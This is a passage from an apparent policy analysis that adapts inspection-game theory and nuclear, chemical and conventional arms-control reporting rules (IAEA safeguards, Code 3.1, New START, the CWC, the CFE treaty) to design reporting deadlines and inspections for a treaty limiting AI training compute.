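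*On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game* (Krieger, 2008) solves a version small enough to check by hand. The year has three periods of four months, and the inspector can make one extra visit, at the end of April or the end of August. If a violation starts at the moment of a visit, the inspector does not detect it until the next visit.

| Violation starts | Time undetected with an April visit | Time undetected with an August visit |
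|---|---|---|
| Start of January | 4 months | 8 months |
| End of April | 8 months | 4 months |
| End of August | 4 months | 4 months |

If the violator knows the date of the visit, it can always go undetected for eight months, by starting at the end of April if the visit is in April and in January if the visit is in August. If the inspector secretly tosses a coin to choose between April and August, starting in January or at the end of April gives the violator an average of six months, and starting at the end of August gives it four. The inspector can't get the average below six months, because the violator can also toss a coin to choose between starting in January and at the end of April.

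*Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* (Diamond, 1982) gives the solution when visits can take place on any day. If the inspector adds one visit before the year-end inspection and the violator knows its date, the best date is the middle of the year, and the violator has about 183 days before detection. If the date is random and secret, the average time before detection falls to 1/e of a year (e is about 2.718), or 134 days. The inspector never chooses a date after about day 231, because the year-end inspection is then close enough.

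This advantage disappears if the violator can see each inspection and start immediately afterwards. *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) analyses that case. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) brings the results together and shows that, when inspectors make no errors, evenly spaced visits on published dates are as good as any random schedule. With k extra visits, the violator has 1/(k + 1) of a year before being detected.

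| Extra inspections in the year | Average time undetected if the violator sees each one | If the violator sees none of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 183 days | 134 days |
| 2 | 122 days | 78 days |
| 3 | 91 days | 55 days |

Inspections that miss violations weaken both kinds of schedule. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, extended Diamond's one-visit model to allow for errors. If the visit misses half of all violations, the average time a violation goes undetected rises from 134 days to about 221. If the violator can see the visit, Avenhaus and Krieger's formula gives a rise from 183 days to 243.

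The column that applies to compute depends on how the violator operates. Avenhaus notes that a violator who has to commit to a starting date in advance is in the same position as one who can't see the inspections. A hidden programme that has to start as soon as its chips are ready might be in that position. The operator of a declared cluster can watch the inspectors leave and start a run the same day, so surprise visits would gain little over regular ones. Checks that the operator can't anticipate or react to should still be random. Shavit wants snapshots taken at random moments because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in false weights just before each one.

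Random dates also reduce only the average delay. In Krieger's example, the longest possible delay is still eight months. In Diamond's, it increases from half a year to nearly a full year, because inspectors may visit in early January and the violator may start the next day. The average is the wrong thing to minimise for a treaty that aims to stop a run, because a 29-day run has already succeeded if inspectors catch it on day 30.

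*Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) sets a critical time within which inspectors must detect a violation. Fixed inspection dates work if inspectors can check often enough to meet that limit every time, because the violator then gains nothing from knowing the dates. Otherwise, a violator who has seen the timetable knows exactly when it is safe to cheat. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes a classic model by Melvin Dresher in which an inspector has fewer inspections than periods to cover, and the violator can count the visits. Both sides then do best by choosing at random in each period.

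Suppose a run takes 30 days and the inspectorate can check a site in only four of twelve 30-day periods. If the dates are published, a violator can choose any of the eight unchecked periods, but if they are random, it faces a one-in-three chance of detection whichever period it picks, even if it keeps count of the visits. A treaty could therefore keep its reporting dates fixed, so that a missing report is obvious, and let the inspectorate decide in secret which reports to check on site.

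## How nuclear safeguards set their reporting and inspection cycles

Nuclear safeguards combine fixed reporting dates with inspections that a state can only partly predict. Under agreements from the early 1970s, countries without nuclear weapons send the IAEA regular accounts of their civil nuclear material, and its inspectors check those accounts on site. To decide how often to inspect, the IAEA started from the time a government would need to turn the material into a bomb.

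### Working back from the time a bomb takes

The IAEA's template for safeguards agreements is *The Structure and Content of Agreements* (INFCIRC/153). Its stated objective is the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use, for weapons or unknown purposes. The template does not put a number on "timely" or "significant". According to Cochran's critical review, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), a group of technical advisers proposed figures in 1977.

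A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA's current safeguards glossary (2022) sets it at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 percent uranium-235 or more. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report on Iran, estimates that the country had 441 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent in June 2025. That is about ten significant quantities.

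*Conversion time* is how long a state would need to turn material in a given form into finished metal parts for a bomb. The estimates assume that the state already has every plant it needs, has rehearsed the process, and has built and tested the rest of the weapon. They leave out transport and final assembly. Completion time is the nearest equivalent for compute, since it assumes that the cluster is already running and the software and data are ready.

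The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) defines *detection time* as the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its detection. Detection time should roughly match the conversion time, according to the glossary. The glossary then sets timeliness goals, which are target detection times for broad classes of material. The IAEA uses these goals to decide how often inspectors should visit.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal in 2001 |
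|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides or other pure compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated (used) reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The 2022 edition keeps the same conversion times and significant quantities. Its chapter on safeguards concepts no longer lists the timeliness goals, but the IAEA still uses at least some of them. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), a February report to its governing board, the agency says it reminded Iran in July 2025 that the goal for highly enriched uranium was one month and that a check on the stock was already overdue. The June report describes an inspection of the Bushehr nuclear power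 plant as part of a regular quarterly cycle, which fits the three-month goal for irradiated fuel.

The IAEA now applies such figures more flexibly. Its older inspection rules assumed that any state might have the means to convert diverted material. It now designs an approach for each country by analysing the routes that country could take to a bomb. The 2022 glossary therefore redefines detection time as the time available to detect a step on such a route, for example the time between the diversion and the end of the route.

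An inspectorate for compute could set its detection times in the same way. It would have several months to detect the diversion of chips that still need installing, but only the length of a training run to detect the misuse of chips in a declared cluster.

### The objection that a month is too long

Cochran accepts the IAEA's estimate that turning metal into finished bomb parts takes 7 to 10 days. He estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less in 1945. He is puzzled that the IAEA allows itself a month to detect the diversion. A government that diverted plutonium metal just after a monthly inspection could finish the parts about three weeks before the inspectors returned. Even if it chose the day at random, an inspection would come before the parts were finished only 23 to 33 percent of the time.

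He also thinks the upper estimate of three weeks for compounds is too long, because a small shielded laboratory could produce enough plutonium metal for a few bombs in a few days. He adds that actual inspections were less frequent than the goals implied, because the IAEA was short of resources and member countries resisted.

Cochran argues that both the conversion time and the one-month goal are far too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a state from finishing a weapon. There would not even be time for the IAEA's staff to report to its governing board and for the board to report to the UN Security Council. Shorter goals would not fully meet this objection because, as with a three-day training run, no interval would be short enough.

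The IAEA defends the goals as a tool for planning inspections. Cochran himself records that the advisers of 1977 offered their figures as provisional guidelines, not requirements, and that the IAEA accepted them as such. The February report calls the timeliness goals performance targets, which set how often and how intensively inspectors need to check to provide assurance. The INFCIRC/153 template also lists deterrence through the risk of early detection as an objective, and a one-in-three chance of early discovery may deter some governments. The conversion times also describe a worst case, since a state without a secret, tested metal workshop would need longer.

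This defence is reasonable up to a point, but anyone who makes it must accept that monthly inspections may come too late to stop a well-prepared state. The parties to a compute treaty should likewise not rely on monthly usage reports to warn them of a very short run.

The size of a significant quantity is also in dispute. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed cutting the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth, because a skilled designer needs much less material. A compute treaty's FLOP limit is open to the same objection whenever better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability.

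### Sudden and gradual diversion

The IAEA's 2022 glossary distinguishes *abrupt diversion*, in which a state takes a significant quantity all at once, from *protracted diversion*, in which it takes that quantity a little at a time. The timeliness goals are meant for abrupt diversion, which inspectors try to catch by visiting a plant between its full inventories. To catch protracted diversion, they compare the amount of material that should be in the plant, given its opening stock, receipts and shipments, with what is actually there.

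Small thefts can go undetected because of errors in that comparison. Cochran gives the example of a pilot plant that extracts plutonium from 80 tonnes of used fuel a year. The fuel is about 1 percent plutonium, so about 800 kg passes through the plant annually. If the accounts are accurate to between 0.5 and 1 percent, 4 to 8 kg, or up to one significant quantity, could go missing each year without being noticed. Some commercial plants are ten times as large, and he thinks a state could take a significant quantity from one of them in about a month.

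For compute, in an abrupt violation, an operator would switch an entire cluster of 100,000 chips to a prohibited run of 10²⁵ FLOP for three days. In a protracted violation, the operator would use only 1,000 of those chips and take 292 days. Over a 30-day reporting period, the slower run uses 30,000 chip-days, or 1 percent of the cluster's total, which an inspectorate might attribute to faults and testing. Over a year, a 1 percent accounting error amounts to 365,000 chip-days, more than the 292,000 the run needs. Short reporting periods therefore help detect the fast run, but the inspectorate also has to add up unexplained chip-days over a year or more to detect the slow one.

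Checking more often also produces more false alarms. According to its 2001 glossary, the IAEA usually keeps the chance that a statistical test wrongly shows missing material to 5 percent or less. At 5 percent, testing each of 100 data centres once a year would produce about 5 false alarms a year, and testing them monthly would produce about 60. Inspectors would have to investigate each one, so states may be able to report more often than the body reading their reports can handle.

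The 2022 glossary also describes the trick of borrowing nuclear material from another plant for the duration of an inspection. Operators could do this with chips if a country's data centres reported their holdings on different dates, because a truckload of chips moved between them could appear in two reports. Using the same reference date for every site in the country would make that much harder.

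### What states report, and by when

Under INFCIRC/153, a state first reports all its nuclear material as of the end of the month in which the agreement took effect, and must send this report within 30 days of that date. It then reports changes in its stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occurred. Within 30 days of each physical count, it also sends a material balance report, which compares the count with the books. If it believes that material may have gone missing beyond an agreed limit, it must send a special report "without delay". The equivalent of this special report in a compute treaty would be an event notification.

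The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text the IAEA's board approved in 1997, adds slower reports on a wider range of activities. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) gives the deadlines. The first declarations are due within 180 days and cover subjects including the buildings on nuclear sites, uranium mines, research and future plans. Updates for each calendar year are due by 15 May the following year, and reports on exports of specialised equipment are due within 60 days of the end of each quarter.

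The table shows how old the IAEA's newest data would be if a state met every deadline exactly and counted its material once a year.

| Report | Newest data at their freshest | Newest data at their oldest |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in stock (monthly) | 30 days | 61 days |
| Material balance (yearly) | 30 days | 395 days |
| Equipment exports (quarterly) | 60 days | 152 days |
| Sites, research and plans (yearly) | 135 days | 500 days |

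Even the monthly reports are too slow for the one-month timeliness goal. A state that ships plutonium on 1 March may wait until 30 April to report it. The IAEA can still aim for one month because inspectors also measure the material when they visit and check the operator's records, which must show how much material should be in the plant at any time. Operators can also seal declarations in advance for inspectors to open later. A compute treaty could similarly allow reports to lag by several weeks if inspectors had prompt access to up-to-date logs at the data centre.

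Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors have to give only 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site, according to a US Department of Energy summary (2021). INFCIRC/153 also lets them carry out some randomly chosen routine inspections without notice.

Governments account for much of the reporting lag. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, requires American companies to file their export forms within 15 days of the end of the quarter and their annual updates by 31 January. That leaves the US government about 45 days to process the export reports and 104 days for the annual updates. Companies that own AI chips may need more or less time, but these deadlines suggest that a treaty could shorten the lag considerably without requiring companies to file any sooner.

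The Additional Protocol gives states 180 days after it enters into force to submit their initial declarations. A deadline that long would be risky for compute, because an undeclared cluster of 10,000 chips could complete six runs of 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, one after another. The 30-day deadline in INFCIRC/153 is a better model for the first report on chip holdings, even if the state has to correct some details later.

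The guidelines also have two features that would be easy to copy. A state with nothing to report is to send a declaration marked "Nothing to Declare" or "No Change", so the IAEA can tell an empty report from a missing one. The IAEA also asks states to send their updates early if they can, because so many arrive on 15 May. A compute treaty's inspectorate would have the same problem if every party had to report on the same day. The parties could stagger the deadlines between countries while keeping one reference date within each country.

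### Code 3.1 and plants under construction

The IAEA's rule on new plants shows the problem with setting a declaration deadline too late. INFCIRC/153 leaves the exact deadline to the Subsidiary Arrangements, technical rules that the IAEA agrees separately with each state. The 1976 version of one of these rules, Code 3.1, asked states to report a new plant normally no later than 180 days before nuclear material first arrived. *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* (Acton, 2009) explains that this did not give the IAEA enough time to plan its safeguards. The IAEA therefore changed the rule in the early 1990s. The modified Code 3.1 requires states to report a new plant as soon as they decide to build it or authorise construction, and then to supply more detail as the design develops.

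Iran accepted the new rule in February 2003, shortly after the discovery of its secret enrichment plant at Natanz. In March 2007 it told the IAEA that it was going back to the old 180-day rule. In September 2009 it disclosed another enrichment plant, still under construction near Qom. Iran's president called the plant "perfectly legal", a position that depended on the old rule.

Acton argues that Iran broke its obligations regardless of when it decided to build the plant. The United States said construction began before March 2007, while Iran still accepted the new rule. If Iran decided later, the rule still applied, because under INFCIRC/153 a state can change its Subsidiary Arrangements only by agreement with the IAEA. Iran objected that its parliament had never ratified the change. Acton replies that parliament had not ratified the original arrangements either, and that Iran had often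 agreed to other changes without a vote. The IAEA's head confirmed on 30 September 2009 that Iran was in violation.

Iran stopped applying the modified rule again on 23 February 2021, with a different argument. In a statement carried by its state news agency, IRNA (2024), Iran said the rule was one of the voluntary measures it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. It claimed a right under the deal to stop these measures after the United States withdrew and European governments failed to keep their commitments. The IAEA regards the rule as a legal obligation, and the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, also maintains that Iran cannot suspend it alone. Acton's account supports them on this point, since Iran had accepted the rule twelve years before the deal. According to the IAEA's June report, Iran is the only country with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards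 agreement that does not apply the rule.

As a result, the IAEA has received no early design information for reactors that Iran has publicly announced. Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. The IAEA cancelled its planned visit. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that inspectors had still not seen the plant in November 2026, and that the IAEA had also lost knowledge about Iran's wider programme. Inspectors might have been able to visit before the war if Iran had declared the plant earlier.

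A deadline tied to the arrival of a data centre's first chips would repeat the weakness of the old Code 3.1. If satellite images showed a large, undeclared data centre under construction, the government could say it had intended to declare the site in time. The other parties would then have to wait for the chips, and once 100,000 of them were operating, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take three days. If the declaration were due when the government decided to build, the undeclared building would itself be a violation. At declared sites, inspectors would have the whole construction period to study the plans and agree on monitoring equipment.

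Outsiders find it hard to date a decision to build, however, as the argument over Qom shows. A compute treaty could add a trigger that leaves better evidence, such as the start of groundworks, a contract for grid power or an order for chips. It would also need to cover the conversion of existing buildings, because an operator can install AI chips in an ordinary data centre without new construction. Recipients of early declarations would learn about a country's expansion plans long before the chips arrive, which is a reason to send the declarations to the inspectorate first.

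The dispute also bears on whether a treaty should put its deadlines in its main text or in technical rules. The IAEA could tighten Code 3.1 by exchanging letters with each state, without reopening the main agreement. As training runs get faster, compute deadlines will need the same flexibility. But Iran exploited the lower status of the technical rules to argue that they did not bind it. A compute treaty could reduce that risk by stating in its main text that the technical rules are binding and that no party may suspend them on its own.

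### Longer intervals for states in good standing

States can earn less frequent inspections. The 2001 glossary allows longer timeliness goals where the IAEA has concluded, and continues to conclude, that a country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. It doesn't say how much longer. The reasoning follows from the assumptions behind the conversion times. A country with no secret plant for converting diverted material has to build one first, which gives inspectors more time.

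The IAEA first drew what it calls the *broader conclusion* about a country in 1999. For a country to qualify, according to the 2022 glossary, it must have both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, and the IAEA must find no sign that it has diverted declared material, misused declared plants or hidden any nuclear activity. The IAEA can then check certain plants in that country less than it otherwise would, so the country has in effect accepted wider disclosure in exchange for lighter inspection.

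Prompt reporting also counts in a state's favor. INFCIRC/153 lists the promptness of a state's reports among the criteria for how often inspectors visit, and the 2022 glossary gives the timeliness and completeness of reports as an example of the cooperation that the IAEA considers when it plans its work in a country. The 30-day deadlines stay the same for a state with a good record. Adjusting inspections to a state's record while keeping deadlines fixed would also be sensible for compute, because inspections are expensive and intrusive, while regular reports cost little once a state has a system for producing them. Common deadlines also make it easier to compare an exporter's figures with an importer's.

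A good record would justify a smaller reduction in checks on usage than in checks on holdings. If an inspectorate is confident that a country has no hidden chips, a violator there would need months to divert and install enough for a hidden cluster, so inspectors could reasonably check the country's holdings less often. But a declared cluster can start a prohibited run at any time. A good record may make such a run less likely, which could justify some reduction in usage checks, but it doesn't give inspectors any more time if one occurs.

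### Where chips differ from nuclear material

Plutonium that a state has put in a bomb is missing from its civil stock, so an inspector who arrives late can still find the loss unless the state conceals it. A prohibited run does not use up chips in this way. They can go back to answering users' questions afterwards, and inspectors who count them on the next reference date will find all of them in place. The run uses up chip-time, so an account of chip-days is the closer equivalent of a nuclear material balance. That account depends on the operator's logs, whereas inspectors can weigh and measure plutonium themselves.

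Nuclear work also tends to leave physical traces. Cochran quotes the nuclear analyst Marvin Miller, who says that inspectors became dramatically better at detecting secret production of highly enriched uranium in declared plants after 1995, when they began collecting and analysing particles from surfaces inside the plants. A training run leaves no comparable trace on a chip, so inspectors would need something like Shavit's proposed snapshots as a lasting record, and the chips would have to be saving them before the run began.

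A significant quantity of plutonium is enough for roughly one bomb, but an operator can use the same cluster to repeat a violation indefinitely. With 100,000 chips, an operator could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP every three days, or about 30 in a 90-day reporting interval. Missing an inspection of a cluster could therefore have worse consequences than missing one at a store that holds a single significant quantity.

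For a reporting schedule, the largest difference between nuclear material and compute is that the time a violator needs keeps falling for compute. The IAEA printed the same conversion times in 2022 as in 2001 because the chemistry and metalworking had not changed enough to alter them. Better algorithms alone might cut the time needed to train a given AI capability to a third or a tenth within a year. A compute inspectorate can work back from the time a violator needs, as the IAEA does, but it would have to recalculate that time at least once a year.

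## How arms control treaties combine periodic data and prompt notifications

States report to the IAEA rather than directly to the governments that want to know what they are doing. Military rivals have often done without such an intermediary. Under New START, the most recent treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, each government reported directly to the other and sent its own inspectors to check. Reporting gave an adversary information about a country's forces, so both sides had reasons to report slowly as well as reasons to want prompt data. They therefore set different deadlines for different kinds of information.

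New START was in force from February 2011 to February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, it limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. A missile counted as deployed while it was in an operational launcher, such as a silo or a submarine's launch tube. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so the deadlines below describe how the system was meant to work.

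### New START's deadlines

The slowest layer of reporting under New START was a shared database of the numbers, types and locations of the weapons the treaty covered. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate, each side supplied its first data within 45 days of the treaty's entry into force, then replaced the whole set every six months, within 30 days of the end of each period. The reference dates were 1 March and 1 September. START I, the 1991 treaty that New START replaced, had the same six-month cycle. The U.S. State Department's *Annex 1 to Notification Protocol* lists the START I database among the information that the parties could release after three months.

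Between updates, each side had five days to notify the other of nearly any event that changed the database, including routine maintenance. If a crew lifted a missile out of its silo for repairs, for example, both the missile and the silo became non-deployed, which required a notice. The notice gave the type and number of items, their location, the date and any unique identifier for the individual weapon.

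The U.S. Department of Defense publishes the standard forms. Every message carried a serial number that restarted each year, so the recipient could tell if one was missing. A change notice gave both the change and the new total, so the recipient could check its running count immediately instead of waiting up to six months for the next full update. But the recipient could not use serial numbers to detect a message that the other party never wrote, and needed the full update, satellites or inspectors to do so.

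Some messages had to arrive before the event. A party gave at least 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left its factory, so that the other side could point its satellites at the gate. For Russia that usually meant the plant at Votkinsk. Destroying a weapon, or converting it so that it could no longer carry out its nuclear role, involved a longer series of messages:

- a plan for the year, within 20 days of 1 January
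- notice of each conversion or elimination, at least 30 days before work began
- confirmation that work had begun, within five days
- confirmation that it had finished, within five days

A party then had to keep the evidence available long enough for a late observer to confirm the result. After cutting up a bomber, it left the pieces visible to satellites for 60 days. It kept a submarine with converted launch tubes available for inspection at its base for 30 days.

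### The exception for warheads

The treaty counted the warheads actually on each missile, which could be one or several. The five-day rule did not apply to these counts, which the parties updated only every six months.

The figures updated every six months were much older than the data on missiles and launchers. Figures for 1 March were due by 31 March, when they were 30 days old. They remained the latest available until the 1 September figures arrived, which were due by 1 October. By then the March figures were 214 days old. The average age was about 121 days. If both sides met their deadlines, the missile and launcher data were never more than five days behind.

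The delay was probably tolerable for two reasons. Each missile can carry only so many warheads, so prompt data on missiles already capped the total. Extra warheads also stay on the missile, where an inspector can count them months later. The number of declared chips similarly caps usage, but a training run leaves nothing to count afterwards unless something recorded it.

### How inspections filled the gap

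Each side could make 18 inspections a year. Ten of these, called Type One, were at bases with deployed weapons, and eight, called Type Two, were at places such as storage sites, repair plants and test ranges. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* sets out how a Type One visit produced fresh warhead figures:

1. The visiting side gave at least 32 hours' notice of its team's arrival at an airport, without naming the base.
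2. Within four hours of landing, the team named the base it wanted to see.
3. Within one hour of that, the host had to freeze the movement of missiles and any work on their warheads.
4. The host had 24 hours to bring the team to the base.
5. On arrival, the host handed over a written list of the number of warheads on every deployed missile there.
6. The team then chose one missile and counted.

The host had to make a new declaration on demand, at a base it could not predict, and commit to figures for every missile there before it knew which one the inspectors would open. The figures were at most about a day old. Between the six-monthly reports, each side could therefore get up to ten small samples of recent data a year, where its data would otherwise have been months old.

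Ten inspections a year are likely to catch large-scale cheating but can easily miss a few violations. If a party has put extra warheads on 40 of its 400 deployed missiles, all ten inspections go to missile bases, and the inspectors in effect choose missiles at random, they have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile in a year. If the party has overloaded only four, the chance is about 10 percent. Extra warheads on four missiles would hardly alter the nuclear balance, so the parties could accept the risk of missing them.

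The same quota would be nearly useless against a training run that left no record. If a country has 100 declared data centres and one of them carries out a 29-day prohibited run, ten visits to random sites on random days have less than a 1 percent chance of reaching that site during the run. If the chips keep snapshots for a year, as in Shavit's proposal, and a single visit is enough to find an incriminating snapshot, ten visits over the following year have roughly a 10 percent chance of detecting the run. A freeze would have to cover jobs and logs as well as hardware, because an operator could not empty a data centre in an hour but could stop a job and start deleting logs within minutes.

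Both sides announced in February 2018 that they had met the treaty's limits, so its record mostly covers two parties that wanted to comply. That record is good evidence that rivals can keep up such a schedule for years, but much weaker evidence that the schedule would have caught a party determined to cheat.

### Missile-test telemetry

Telemetry is the technical data that a missile broadcasts during a test flight, and the parties exchanged it more slowly than anything else. A joint commission met in the first 65 days of each year to discuss the previous year's launches. Each side had 60 days from the commission's decision to hand over recordings, for up to five launches a year. If the commission decided on day 65, the recordings could arrive 125 days after a launch on 31 December of the previous year, or 489 days after a launch on 1 January of that year.

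The parties could wait to exchange telemetry because no limit in New START depended on it. The Arms Control Association explains that START I had required far more sharing to monitor missile development, whereas New START did not restrict new types of missile and its parties exchanged the data to promote openness. A compute treaty would limit usage itself, so verifying that limit would depend on usage data.

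One feature of the arrangement is still worth copying, because a long lag does less damage when the recipient already has something to compare the data with. Before any launch whose data it might share, a party had to disclose the broadcast frequencies, and it was not allowed to encrypt or jam the part of the signal that was open to exchange. The other side could therefore record the signal during the flight and check the official recording against its own copy a year later.

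### Chemical weapons: last year's activity and next year's plans

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a problem closer to that of compute, because many of the chemicals it covers have ordinary industrial uses. It sorts the chemicals into three lists, called Schedules. The rules are stricter for riskier chemicals, according to *Controlled Chemicals* by the OPCW, the international body that runs the convention. Schedule 1 chemicals have few if any peaceful uses, and no country may hold more than a tonne of them in total.

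The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to report both past and planned activity at plants that handle Schedule 2 chemicals. Under the treaty text in *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, states have 90 days after the end of each year to declare what their plants produced, processed and consumed. At least 60 days before each year begins, they must also declare what they expect the plants to do that year. If a plant later adds an activity to its plan, the state must declare it at least five days before it starts.

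Data on past activity are therefore between 90 and 455 days old, which is older than New START's warhead figures. The forecasts partly compensate for this delay. The OPCW has to give only 48 hours' notice of a Schedule 2 inspection, so even if a plant adds an activity as late as the rules allow, the inspectorate has three days to decide whether to be there when it starts. The following spring, the inspectorate can compare the plan with the declared result. It would have reason to question a plant that forecast ten tonnes but reported two, or one that used far more raw material than its output required.

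Under the convention, states must declare a plant site above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical, but the site becomes subject to routine inspection only at ten times those amounts, so the inspectorate learns about many sites and concentrates its visits on fewer. It must choose sites so that nobody can predict the exact date of an inspection, which fits the earlier argument for fixed reports and secret inspection schedules. The list of declared sites that other governments can request gives names, locations and main activities, but not quantities or production capacity.

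Schedule 1 has longer notice periods. Under the *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, both the sending and the receiving state must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before a transfer, except for tiny medical shipments of one toxin. States must declare a new production facility at least 180 days before it starts operating, and give the same notice of changes to an existing one. The 180 days give the state and the OPCW time to agree on detailed inspection procedures, which they must do before the facility may operate.

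### Europe: tanks, aircraft and exercises

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, limited tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Its *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information* required every party to send its full data to all the others on 15 December each year. The data described the following 1 January, so each set arrived 17 days before the date it described and was at most 348 days old when the next set arrived. An army can usually predict what it will own in two weeks, and the owner of a data centre could make such a short forecast just as easily.

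Two other rules covered the months between annual reports. A party had to give 42 days' notice of any permanent change in the organisation of its forces. If a unit's holdings in any category changed by 10 percent or more from the last annual figures, the party had five days to report the new number. Because the threshold applied to the total change since the annual report, a party could not avoid reporting a large change by splitting it into smaller ones.

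Parties to the treaty also submitted their first declaration on the day they signed. They then had 90 days to correct the data, and corrections counted as valid from the day of signature. A compute treaty could use the same rule to get a first chip count quickly without punishing honest mistakes.

The Vienna Document, a separate agreement on military transparency in Europe, follows the same December calendar and adds advance notice of exercises. Governments notify one another before an activity involving at least 9,000 troops and allow observers at one involving at least 13,000, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012). The German Federal Foreign Office says Russia stopped applying the document in March 2022, though many other states still do. Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications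 of Artificial Intelligence*, considers how measures of this type could make military uses of AI more predictable. Voluntary briefings might be enough for that aim, which is less demanding than enforcing a limit on training.

### The common pattern

| | New START | Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedule 2 | Conventional Armed Forces in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | Every six months, within 30 days | Every year, within 90 days | Every year, 17 days before the reference date |
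| Oldest the newest full report can be | 214 days | 455 days | 348 days |
| Notice after a change | 5 days, except for warheads | None | 5 days, for changes of 10 percent or more |
| Advance notice | 48 hours for missiles leaving a factory, 30 days for conversions | 60 days before the year, 5 days for additions | 42 days for reorganisations |

All three regimes collect full inventories slowly. New START and the European treaty keep theirs current with prompt notices, while the chemical convention relies on forecasts. A full inventory can arrive late because it takes a lot of work to compile and serves mainly as a check on everything else. A single change is easy to report, but the report soon loses its value.

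The length of advance notice seems to depend on how long the observer needs to prepare. Aiming a satellite takes a day or two, and New START required 48 hours' notice. Negotiating inspection procedures for a new chemical facility takes months, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 180 days. Longer notice would add little and would reveal the notifying state's plans earlier than necessary.

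### Matching the layers to compute

Like New START's six-monthly database, a *stock count* of chips would list types, numbers and locations as of a common reference date. New START allowed each side 800 launchers and bombers, so the parties could report on each weapon individually. But a single large data centre may hold 100,000 chips, and replacing 5 percent of them a year would mean about 14 changes a day. An AI treaty would therefore have to require notices only for larger changes, as the European treaty did.

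A percentage threshold would be risky for chips, though. Suppose a country has 100 sites with 10,000 chips each. With a 10 percent threshold, every site could lose 999 chips without the state having to send a notice. Together they would lose 99,900, enough for a very large hidden cluster. The next full count should reveal the loss, but only if the state reports honestly or inspectors check. Adding a threshold for the whole country to the one for each site would close most of this gap.

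For a *chip transfer*, the best model is the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that both states notify, because two notices from governments with different interests are harder to falsify than one. The convention requires notice 30 days before a transfer of Schedule 1 chemicals, which states may trade only in small amounts and for a few purposes. That timing suits chips less well, since they are ordinary commercial goods that ship constantly. Epoch AI assumes that new chips take about three months to come into use, so a notice five days after shipment would usually still be early enough.

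New START's 48-hour rule is harder to apply to chips. A satellite may spot a missile leaving Votkinsk, but it cannot distinguish a lorry full of chips from any other lorry, so someone would have to count the chips as they leave the factory. This is more feasible than it sounds because TSMC makes most advanced chips, but TSMC's home government would have to take part even if neither the buyer nor the seller was based there. The rule would work least well for moves between two sites in the same country, because no second government is involved.

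The chemical convention requires 180 days' notice of a new site, but it shares the weakness of the IAEA's old Code 3.1 because the notice period is counted back from the start of operations. Its requirement to agree on inspection procedures before operations begin is more useful. For compute, this would mean that an operator could not switch on a new cluster until the inspectorate had approved the monitoring arrangements. States would probably accept this only if the inspectorate also had a deadline, since a rival with influence over it could otherwise delay a competitor's data centre by prolonging the talks.

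The start of a large run is the hardest event to match to a treaty precedent. New START's notices of conversions, the Vienna Document's notices of exercises and the chemical convention's five-day rule seem similar. But a party that skipped a notice under either military agreement risked detection, because satellites can pick out a dismembered bomber or 9,000 soldiers on the move. From outside, a prohibited run in a declared data centre may look like heavy use of existing models to answer users' questions, so a missing notice would raise no alarm unless someone was monitoring the chips. The chemical convention faces more of this problem than the military agreements do, because a plant can secretly make the wrong product, and it relies on inspectors who examine records and take samples.

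Five days' notice would also be too short to stop a very fast training run before it finished if checking and response took two weeks. The convention's combination of an annual forecast and later additions might suit developers, whose plans change often, but a forecast of next year's training runs would be especially valuable to competitors.

Separate thresholds for notice and inspection would be easier to adopt. A treaty might require notice of any run above 10²⁴ FLOP and send inspectors only to those above 10²⁵, the same tenfold gap as in Schedule 2. The drafters would still have to decide when a run starts. Enlarging a military exercise from 5,000 troops to 13,000 means moving 8,000 more people, but a developer can start a small training run and let it continue if the results are good. The duty to notify would therefore have to apply before the running total of operations crossed the threshold,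 whatever the developer had planned.

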